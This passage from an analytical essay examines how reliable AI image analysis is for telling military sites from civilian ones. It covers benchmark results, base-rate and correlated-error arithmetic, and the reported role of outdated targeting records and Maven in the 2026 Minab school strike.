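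Köksal has put the code, the trained models and both sets of images online in a repository, aybora's *SAMChat*. Other researchers could use them to measure the missing false-alarm rate if they had a few hundred images of quarries, sewage works and former missile bases.

### Tests of land use

Tests on ordinary land use, rather than military sites, have had mixed results. *GeoVision Labeler* (Hacheme, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model describes a satellite image in words and a language model picks a category from that description. Neither model was specially trained for the task. The best combination of models for each test was right 93 per cent of the time when deciding only whether a patch of ground had buildings on it, 71 per cent with a standard set of 21 kinds of land use, and 57 per cent with a set of 45.

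Much of the difficulty lay in telling similar categories apart. Accuracy rose to as much as 86 per cent when a language model merged the 21 categories into five broad groups. Similarly, in an automated imagery report, "large industrial or institutional compound" may be reliable while "barracks" is a guess, even though the same model wrote both with equal confidence.

Specialised training helped here too. On the 21 categories, an older image classifier trained on labelled examples scored 91 per cent, and a model with extra training on satellite images scored 96 per cent. The general models in the study were small or are now out of date, so current ones may have closed some of the gap.

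But even a perfect score on such a test would not show that a model can tell what a site is used for. The categories include beaches, forests, car parks and aeroplanes, which a person can recognise by sight. None of them requires a model to tell a school from a barracks with the same kind of roof. A useful test of that would use pairs of buildings that look alike from above but have different uses, confirmed by local records or visits. To avoid rewarding guesses, it would also need to accept "cannot tell from the image" as an answer and give credit when that was right.

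### How the question changes the answer

Köksal and Alatan also tried three ways of questioning the 72-billion-parameter model about their 318 missile sites, using the same images each time. When they asked it to explain the image, it used a military word for 101 sites, a recall of 32 per cent. When they asked a yes-or-no question, along the lines of "Is this a military area?", it correctly identified 245 (77 per cent). When they had it choose the area's purpose from a list that included "military", it correctly identified 219 (69 per cent).

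One explanation is that the open request understates what the model can recognise. A description of a ring of concrete pads in a desert can be accurate without containing the word "military", and a direct question brings the subject up. The other is that a leading question makes the model more likely to answer "yes" whatever the image shows. Every image in this comparison showed a missile site, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 318 out of 318.

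The comparison has no results for civilian images, so it does not show how much of the gain was real. The yes-or-no question's recall would be 77 per cent whether it also produced a "yes" for 10 per cent of civilian sites or for 60 per cent. At 10 per cent, a "yes" would be nearly eight times as common for military sites as for civilian ones, which would make it good evidence that a site is military. At 60 per cent, it would be only about 1.3 times as common, and almost worthless as evidence.

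Köksal and Alatan take a similar view. They point out that the direct questions give the model a strong hint and turn the task into verification, and they prefer the open request for measuring what a model can do unaided.

Giving a model a list of possible answers can also make it less accurate. In one of the combinations that Hacheme and colleagues tested, adding the 21 categories to the request for a description cut accuracy from 71 to 52 per cent. They suggest that long lists make the descriptions worse. With a different vision model, however, the list made little difference. Because a prompt can affect one model differently from another, each system needs its own check.

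A reader who gets a report saying "military features present" should ask for the exact prompt that produced it. If the prompt mentioned the military, the simplest check is to run it again on images of several similar sites known to be civilian. If the software also reports military features at a sewage works and a secondary school, its answer about the original site is much weaker evidence.

An informal trial of much newer models, reported in *Could AI Have Recommended Bombing an Iranian School?*, lacks this check. After the strike on the school in Minab, Penn, a marketing analyst who works with AI, gave five AI models an unlabelled Google Earth image of the school's coordinates. Penn asked for a detailed description and added, "do you see any military or police activity?" By Penn's reading, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 Expert and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the place as a military or police site,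 while GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Qwen3.5 Plus did not.

The trial used one image and one leading prompt. Penn reports a single verdict for each model, so it is unclear how often the answers would change if the question were repeated. The trial also included no other schools for comparison. If the three models that found military activity at Minab also found it at schools in quiet suburbs, the prompt or the models would be at fault; otherwise, something in this image must have prompted the answer.

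The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Penn asked about the whole image, not the school building, so "yes" may have been a correct answer if the image included part of that base. Qwen's success is also hard to interpret. Penn says it identified the site exactly, which could mean that it recognised a well-known location rather than inferring the building's use from its appearance.

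Penn goes too far in inferring that three of the four American models would have agreed to bomb the school, because nobody asked them to recommend a target. The trial does show that recent models can disagree about the same picture, so asking a second model is an easy way to find out whether an answer is stable. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, since they may share training material and make the same mistakes.

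### Performance outside the test set

A model usually does best on images similar to those it trained on. A week into its first combat trials, Maven's software could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Livingstone's article cites later, lower figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

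The tests covered different objects and sensors, so the drop from 80 to 60 per cent doesn't show that the software got worse. The figures also don't measure how often Maven would mistake a school for a barracks, because the task was to identify objects such as tanks and aircraft. "Accuracy" here may mean something close to recall, with no separate count of false alarms. Human analysts also got about one object in six wrong.

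Unfamiliar surroundings seem to explain many of the failures. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Maven's training images were skewed towards deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the programme, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

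Retraining can partly fix these problems. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how American staff gathered new satellite images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv after Russia's invasion in 2022, and had the algorithms retrained on them overnight. The software then began to find things. But those thousands of tanks were unusually clear training examples, because they were on a main road and not hidden among civilian buildings. There is no comparable supply of examples for converted sites, which tend to be unusual in different ways.

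A model's accuracy can also fall when the sensor and viewing angle change. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that did well under ideal conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that on this data it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own confidence was 90 percent.

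The figures come from an official's remarks, and "maybe about" suggests that they are rough, but the mechanism is well known. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls such systems "brittle", meaning that they can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. A common cause of brittleness is training on too many images from one viewpoint. Simpson likewise blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get. Developers sometimes generate artificial images, which help only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

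The gap between 25 and 90 per cent is a failure of calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To check calibration, a tester collects all the detections with a score of around 90 per cent and counts how many were correct. If about nine in ten were, the score is reliable, at least for images like those in the test. A new sensor, region or season can make detections less accurate without lowering their scores, because the software computes the scores from patterns it learned earlier. A reader who sees "confidence: 90%" in a report therefore needs to know which images that figure was checked against.

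### What has been reported since 2024

CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has, "by all accounts", improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. Ordinary progress in computer vision makes a large improvement likely, so the 60 per cent figure is probably out of date. Without a newer figure, though, outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is or whether it extends to look-alikes.

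Evidence from other systems is mixed. Manson says automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the sea and air drones the Pentagon wants for the Pacific. Algorithms adapted from Maven could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the algorithms to many kinds of drone also held the project back. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open. Fixed bases are easier to find than hidden vehicles, but software that can find them may still confuse them with factories.

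The accuracy a user needs also depends on who else is nearby. Some of Manson's contacts argue that in a war at sea, once civilian ships have had time to leave, an algorithm would only need to detect that something is there. That would not be enough on land, especially in a city. A detection rate from a naval exercise is therefore weak evidence that the same software is accurate enough to use on buildings.

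NGA has begun to vet models before they go into use. DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models. Whitworth said the scheme would recognise high-quality AI and identify areas for improvement. By May 2026, according to SpaceNews, the agency was inviting companies to submit models for a 90-day validation, and accreditation could give them an advantage when bidding for contracts.

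Such a scheme could supply the figures missing from public accounts, provided that the tests are updated as the models and the places where people use them change. Pierson says that targeting models need validation across sensors, conditions and time, but that approval processes tend to freeze a model while the world changes. Classification rules make this worse because they often keep developers from the images they need for retraining. Accreditation is most useful to someone reading a report on a fenced compound if the test images included other fenced compounds that turned out to be civilian, taken by the same sensor in a similar landscape.

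## How many flagged sites will be false alarms

The number of false alarms depends on both the detector's error rate per image and the number of civilian sites it examines. A search of a whole region covers so many civilian sites that even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds.

### A search of 100,000 tiles

Suppose an agency cuts its satellite images of a region into 100,000 tiles, of which 100 show military sites. Its detector has the error rates that Köksal and Alatan measured for their missile-site model. It flags 80.8 per cent of the tiles that show sites (the recall) and 2 per cent of the tiles that don't (100 per cent minus the specificity).

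The detector flags about 81 of the 100 military tiles. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,900 civilian tiles, which is 1,998. Of the 2,079 flags in total, 81 are right, so the precision is about 4 per cent, or roughly 25 false alarms for every real find.

In its own test, the same model had a precision of nearly 99 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, as the figures for 100,000 tiles show:

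| Share of tiles that are military | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 (as in the test) | 53,867 | 667 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,080 | 1,800 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 808 | 1,980 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 81 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Nobody knows the exact base rate before a search, but a rough estimate is often enough, and knowing how the site was selected helps in making one. The base rate is tiny if the software was scanning a whole province, and higher if an analyst submitted the site because of an intercepted message. In the second case, the message can't count again as separate confirmation.

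### What two errors in 100 images can establish

The 2 per cent false-alarm rate comes from two errors on 100 civilian images, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.24 to 7.0 per cent (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval). If the true rate were 7.0 per cent, a test of 100 images would produce two or fewer errors only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.24 per cent, two or more errors would be equally rare.

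The test result is compatible with both ends of the range. At the lower end, the search of 100,000 tiles would produce about 240 false alarms, or three for each real find, and precision would be 25 per cent. At the upper end, it would produce about 7,000 false alarms, or 87 for each real find, and precision would be 1 per cent.

Uncertainty about recall matters much less. The test had 203 missile-site images, which puts the true recall between about 75 and 86 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, precision would be between 3.6 and 4.1 per cent across that range. A tester with money for more images should therefore spend most of it on civilian ones. If a test on 10,000 civilian images produced 200 false alarms, precision in this search would be between about 3.4 and 4.5 per cent. That range would still not account for a region with more look-alikes than the test.

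### Adding a follow-up check

Bayes' rule gives a quick way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A flag's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs at military sites than at civilian ones. It equals the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.808 / 0.02, or about 40. Before the flag, the odds that a tile was military were 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. Multiplying by 40 makes them about 1 to 25, the same 4 per cent as before. The probability is still low, even though the flag is strong evidence, because so few tiles are military.

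Now suppose the agency runs a follow-up check on every flagged tile, with an assumed recall of 90 per cent and specificity of 95 per cent. The check's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. If a tile passes, the odds that it is a real find rise to about 0.73 to 1, a probability of 42 per cent. The check keeps 73 of the 81 real finds and 100 of the 1,998 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so the follow-up is no more likely to wrongly flag a civilian site that the detector flagged than any other civilian site. That is often untrue. If the detector flagged a sewage works because of its ring of round tanks, a second model checking the same picture may flag it for the same reason.

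Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With error rates of 2 and 5 per cent, the search would turn out like this, assuming that 73 real finds pass both checks each time:

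| Correlation between errors | False alarms that pass both checks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 405 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 862 | 8% |
| 0.62 (the highest possible here) | 1,998 | 3.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 removes most of the follow-up's benefit. In the bottom row, the follow-up passes every false alarm, so its only effect is to reject eight real sites.

### Models that share a mistake

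Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge the same true and false claims, using 15 models and five sets of claims. The correlation between the paired models' errors was about 0.25. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted were false. The claims had nothing to do with satellite images, so the correlation for a pair of image checkers could be higher or lower.

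Pairing models from different developers helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgments from its internal activity, using models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When they read the activity another way, that share rose slightly.

Models that answer questions about pictures have the same problem. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 vision-language models from eight families and calculated that together they were equivalent to only about three independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of questions, depending on the test, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it.

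*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar in a test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. More accurate models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike. They make fewer mistakes, but a second such model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

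Choosing models for their diversity helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen this way with equally capable groups, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard exam where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. In a threat assessment, fewer wrong answers are worth having more unanswered questions, because it is useful for readers to know when the models disagree.

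Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. A tester separately asks each model to judge a statement and its opposite, such as "this site is in military use" and "this site is not in military use". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But the check only catches contradictions, so two models that consistently mistake a museum for a working base will pass it.

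A different kind of evidence is less likely than more satellite images to be misleading in the same way. More images of the mill at Al-Hasakah would have shown the same ambiguous layout, but the engineer who built it could say what each building was for.

### The search of south-east China

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a search of about 94,000 square kilometres of land along the coast opposite Taiwan. A public list included 14 missile sites in that area, and people searching the images by eye found two more.

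The researchers trained a neural network on 94 Chinese missile sites outside the area. For each site, they added four images of places five kilometres away, so that the negative examples would show similar landscapes. Köksal and Alatan's test lacked this precaution. The researchers then ran the network on 19.7 million overlapping image squares covering 88,643 square kilometres, and it scored 9,278 of them at 99 per cent confidence or higher. After merging neighbouring detections, they had 2,079 candidate places, which is by coincidence the same as the number of flags in the worked example.

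Fifteen of the candidates were real, so 2,064 were false alarms and precision was 0.7 per cent. The network had also found the sixteenth site, with a score of 99.999 per cent, but the merging program discarded it because the network had not flagged any neighbouring square.

The search still worked very well. The land would fill about 1.35 million squares of that size without overlaps, and only about one in 85,000 of them contained a missile site. A candidate was about 600 times as likely to contain one as a square picked at random. The network also made fewer false detections than expected from its test results. In the test, it wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the negative examples at the 99 per cent threshold, a rate that would have produced about 315,000 detections here. Most of the land was presumably easier to reject than the places used in the test.

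Four people with no experience of analysing imagery then reviewed the candidates. They took 42 minutes on average, little more than a second per candidate. More experienced students who searched the same land unaided took an estimated 57 hours, 81 times as long. The novices found an average of 86 per cent of the 16 sites, and 95 per cent of the places they accepted were real. The students' results were almost the same.

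Human review therefore separated real sites from false ones far better than the follow-up check in the worked example. The novices accepted about 92 per cent of the real candidates they saw and fewer than one in 2,000 of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2,500. But people can share mistakes too. Three of the four novices each accepted one false site, all in the same tenth of the study area, and these may well have been the same site.

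But these figures, like Köksal and Alatan's, don't measure whether anyone was using the sites. Marcum and colleagues counted inactive sites as valid, and explain that a single image often doesn't show whether a site is active, inactive or historical, partly because modern launchers move around.

### Later searches

Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, searched the same area with a newer network. It produced 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites, a precision of 4.5 per cent. They then ran separate detectors on each candidate to look for launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles, and combined the results in different ways:

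| Method | Real sites kept (of 16) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site detector alone | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| With component checks, best result that kept every site | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| With component checks, best overall balance | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| With component checks, highest precision among the leading results | 13 | 8 | 62% |

These precision figures come from counting, so they already include any errors the detectors shared. But they are probably too high for a new region, because the researchers tried over 200 combinations and picked the best based on an area with only 16 sites.

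Cannaday and colleagues also warn about accuracy figures quoted per image. They calculate that a detector that is 99 per cent accurate, run over small overlapping squares, would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres. The number of errors depends on how finely the operator divides the land, so the number of false alarms per thousand square kilometres is more useful. It was about 23 in the 2017 search and about 4 in the 2020 search, before any component checks or human review.

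*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a larger search, in which software covered 119,000 square kilometres in two hours and flagged 3,200 sites as oil and gas wells. Its models had recalls above 90 per cent, but we can't tell from the speed or the recall how many of the 3,200 sites really were wells.

In 2023 the New York Times used AI to look for bomb craters in southern Gaza. The software flagged about 1,600, and reporters checked each one by hand, according to Business Insider (2023). Jordan News adds that the false positives included round shadows and craters from earlier wars. Flagging an old crater is the same kind of error as flagging a converted site. The newspaper ended up with 208 craters large enough to suggest 2,000-pound bombs. Because the reporters also set aside real craters that were too small, 208 in 1,600 is not the software's precision.

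### When to act on a flag

How probable a site must be before someone acts on it depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the site is military, *C* the cost of a false alarm (acting against a civilian site) and *M* the cost of a miss (failing to act against a military one). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because it is a mistake only if the site is civilian. Not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when

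(1 − *p*)*C* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and it differs greatly between actions. These ratios are invented:

| Action | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Take a second look | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Put the site on a watch list | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Strike | 99 : 1 | 99% |

A flag with a 4 per cent chance of being right easily justifies a second look, which wastes only a few minutes if the site is civilian. Putting the site on a watch list takes up satellite time for months, so it needs stronger evidence. It would be justified if an independent follow-up check raised the chance to 42 per cent, but not if the two checks had correlated errors and the chance rose only to 8 per cent. None of these probabilities comes close to justifying a strike, which can kill people and can't be undone.

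When the decision is whether to strike, the harm from a miss is the harm from not striking now. That harm is often small for a fixed building, because the agency can gather more evidence and decide next week. It may be very large if a launcher is about to fire, which lowers the threshold for striking. Anyone who says there is no time to check is therefore arguing for accepting weaker evidence, and should have to show that the urgency is real.

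The probability in this rule must account for the base rate, which a detector's confidence score may not do. All of Marcum and colleagues' 2,079 candidates came from squares that the network had scored at 99 per cent or higher, but fewer than one in a hundred were real. An officer who treated that score as the probability would have thought almost all of them met the threshold for a strike.

High thresholds miss real sites. Getting from 42 per cent to above 99 would take two more independent checks as good as the follow-up, and a rule that required a site to pass all four stages would keep only 59 of the 100 military sites. Missing the other 41 could be terrible if they included missiles aimed at a city. Cannaday and colleagues faced the same choice on a smaller scale. In their table, the highest precision came with three missed sites out of 16.

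For this reason, people who design searches usually prefer to start with a low threshold. *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery* (2021) gives more weight to recall because later processing can remove false alarms but can't recover barns the model missed. Even so, Marcum and colleagues rejected a 50 per cent confidence threshold as too low, because they expected it to produce too many false alarms to be practical.

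The argument for a low threshold is sound for deciding what to look at next, but only if someone removes the false alarms before anyone acts on them. It doesn't justify using the same threshold for a strike.

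## Outdated records and the strike on the school in Minab

A site can be wrongly labeled as military because a detector misreads an image or because the label comes from an old record. In the second case, nobody may look at a new image. This seems to have happened in Minab, in southern Iran, where US missiles killed more than 150 people at the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US target database, the official list of sites that military planners use, reportedly still listed it as military.

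### From naval base to school

Satellite images date the building's conversion to a school fairly precisely. In 2013 the building and the base shared one compound, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times (2026) also found that the watchtowers near the building had been removed, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that the new entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016.

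Together, the changes were good evidence of a new use, because few bases take down their watchtowers and open three entrances to the public. A fence alone would prove little, and bases have sports fields too. The images don't show when lessons began, and officials told the New York Times that this was still unclear. The Washington Post reports that the school may have kept some affiliation with the Guard's navy. Such an affiliation might explain who ran the school, but it wouldn't make the classrooms part of the base.

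The school was easy to find online. It had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

### The note and the warnings

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record.

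The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The problem was well known. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

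Each site in the database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war. When the DIA's information is old, officers are supposed to check it against imagery from NGA, according to the New York Times. But Iran's navy had long been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea, so few people may have had a reason to open the entry.

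Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets also contained repeated general alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that commanders bypassed them. Two of those sources said the reason was "expediency", according to a later CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. An optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, might also have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

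The exact wording of the record isn't public, and accounts of it differ. Sources told the New York Times and Bloomberg that the building had a military or IRGC label. One Washington Post source said the approved target was a "factory". Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but didn't know whether planners had confused it with the school.

### The strike and the death toll

US and Israeli air strikes on Iran began at about 9.45 on a school morning, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). Staff started ringing parents to collect their children, and some parents were at the school when the missiles hit. The provincial governor put the strike on the school at 10.45, while several witnesses put it after 11.15. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three.

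Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the evidence pointed to accurate guided weapons rather than malfunctioning ones. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along about 325 metres of the compound, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. This pattern also suggests a planned attack on a list of buildings that included the school. If a missile aimed at the base had gone astray instead, the database would not have caused the strike on the school.

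The published death tolls differ:

| Source of the figure | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by The Washington Post in March | at least 175 | "many" |
| Iranian state media, cited by The New Arab in July | 182 | 168 |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156 | 120 students |
| The UN fact-finding mission, in September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, in October | at least 157 | 123 |

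The last two figures are the most reliable. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, identified all 157 people in its count by name and looked for independent sources for the names that Iranian officials supplied. The prosecutor's figure, which includes a six-month-old fetus, replaced an earlier official total of 168. State media's figure of 168 children is probably that old total, which someone mistook for the number of children.

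### How firmly each part is known

Public evidence establishes that the building was a school, that a precision strike destroyed it and that roughly 157 people died. It also strongly suggests that the United States was responsible. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has none. In July he told Fox News that an American mistake was "possible", but doubted that anyone could ever establish what happened.

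Everything about what happened inside the US military, including the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and the use of Maven, comes from people who spoke anonymously. Reports from several news organisations agree on the main point, that the information was out of date, but they may share some of the same sources. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were separate.

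The Pentagon has not released its findings. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. A general from outside Central Command then investigated and in April submitted a report, which Central Command has held since. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the general's investigation was meant to replace that stage, but one of CNN's sources said the two could have gone ahead together.

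In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final account of it. According to Airwars, the most the government had said publicly by then was that the attack was "correlated" with US strikes on the base. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, but the findings were still unpublished when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* on 26 November.

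The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A State Department official told CNN that the administration didn't find the mission's report credible (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Iran refused the mission free access to the country and answered only about a quarter of its requests. The mission relied on satellite images, video and dozens of interviews, so its report is a better source on the damage and the dead than on what US officers knew.

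### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely. They described the strike as a common kind of human error in wartime. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades. The official would have been surprised if the site wasn't already on a list before Maven came into use.

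Bloomberg's account in September gave the software a larger role. According to Torpey's summary, officials involved in the Pentagon's review said the site was entered into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. They named over-reliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated satellite imagery. Some users had expected Maven to point out stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

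Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Since the strike, however, Palantir has added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target.

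David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) presents this as his own assessment, not a finding. He is probably right, since even Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision. But this doesn't establish how much the software contributed, because a person can base the final decision on a wrong label and a machine's recommendation.

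The officials who blamed people in March and those who blamed over-reliance in September could both be right, because relying on a program for a check it doesn't perform is a human error. Palantir could also be right if Maven correctly ranked the sites it received. Former officials told O'Connor much the same about the war as a whole. They said the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

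The disagreement is about whether software that recommends targets should check how old its information is. A company can reasonably leave the government to maintain its own database. But a recommendation to strike a building implies that the building is worth striking, and users may well assume that the system has checked this, so Maven's users needed to know if it hadn't.

It is also uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. If the school would have been on the first day's list anyway, Maven only saved some time. Maven contributed more if its ranking put the school there, or if planners checked less because work that used to take hours now took minutes. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than the one from March, which rested on preliminary findings,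 because Bloomberg's sources say the full report had been nearly complete for months by September. Still, unnamed officials may prefer to blame a contractor's product, and the contractor may prefer to blame the data.

If the targeting software did contain warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's account has it, the commanders who bypassed them were not misled by a lack of warnings. The warnings may have been in a different program from the one used by people who trusted Maven, or different people may have seen them. The unpublished report may resolve this.

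Image-recognition software did not mistake the school for a base in any of these accounts. Penn's informal trial, in which several AI models gave conflicting answers about a picture of the site, therefore tested a different failure from the one officials describe. Even a model that recognised schools perfectly would have made no difference unless someone had used it to check the record.

### How an old record gains new confidence

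Suppose an analyst correctly records a building as part of a naval base. Ten years later, a planner loads that record into a targeting program, which adds exact coordinates and a high priority. A language model then writes a paragraph about the "IRGC naval facility". The paragraph has today's date and looks like new analysis, but its information about the building's use is ten years old. If that use has changed, the priority based on it is wrong too. The coordinates may still be correct, but they only show where the building is.

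Just Security warned that if Maven took in old DIA labels without verifying them, it may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". Bloomberg's later report makes it more likely that Maven did take in the labels unverified.

The risk grows with the age of the records. If a fraction *r* of sites change function each year and nobody updates the database, the share of records that are still right after *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With an invented rate of 1 per cent a year, and records that were all correct to begin with, the errors build up like this:

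| Years since anyone confirmed the function | Records still right | Wrong records per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 49 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 96 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 182 |

A record confirmed a year ago only just meets the example threshold of 99 per cent for a strike given earlier. The true rate of change surely varies a great deal. A field of missile silos may stay the same for fifty years, while a building on the edge of a base, next to a growing town, is much more likely to be converted. A targeting program that ignores the age of its records will treat both sites alike.

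Repeating a label doesn't make it more likely to be true. If the database, the targeting program and the written report all call a place a naval facility, the reader still has only one piece of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the second and third mentions have a likelihood ratio of 1, because the software would repeat the label whether or not it was still correct. People who work from the same record have this problem too. Just Security notes that a military lawyer who reviewed the target using the DIA's classification would not have discovered the error.

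Newer images don't help if people use them only to locate the building. According to the Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But Bloomberg found that an image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right and the imagery behind the strike was sharp enough, it probably showed a school. Its age alone would then not explain the mistake, and more likely nobody examined it to see what the building was for.

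### Whether there was time to check

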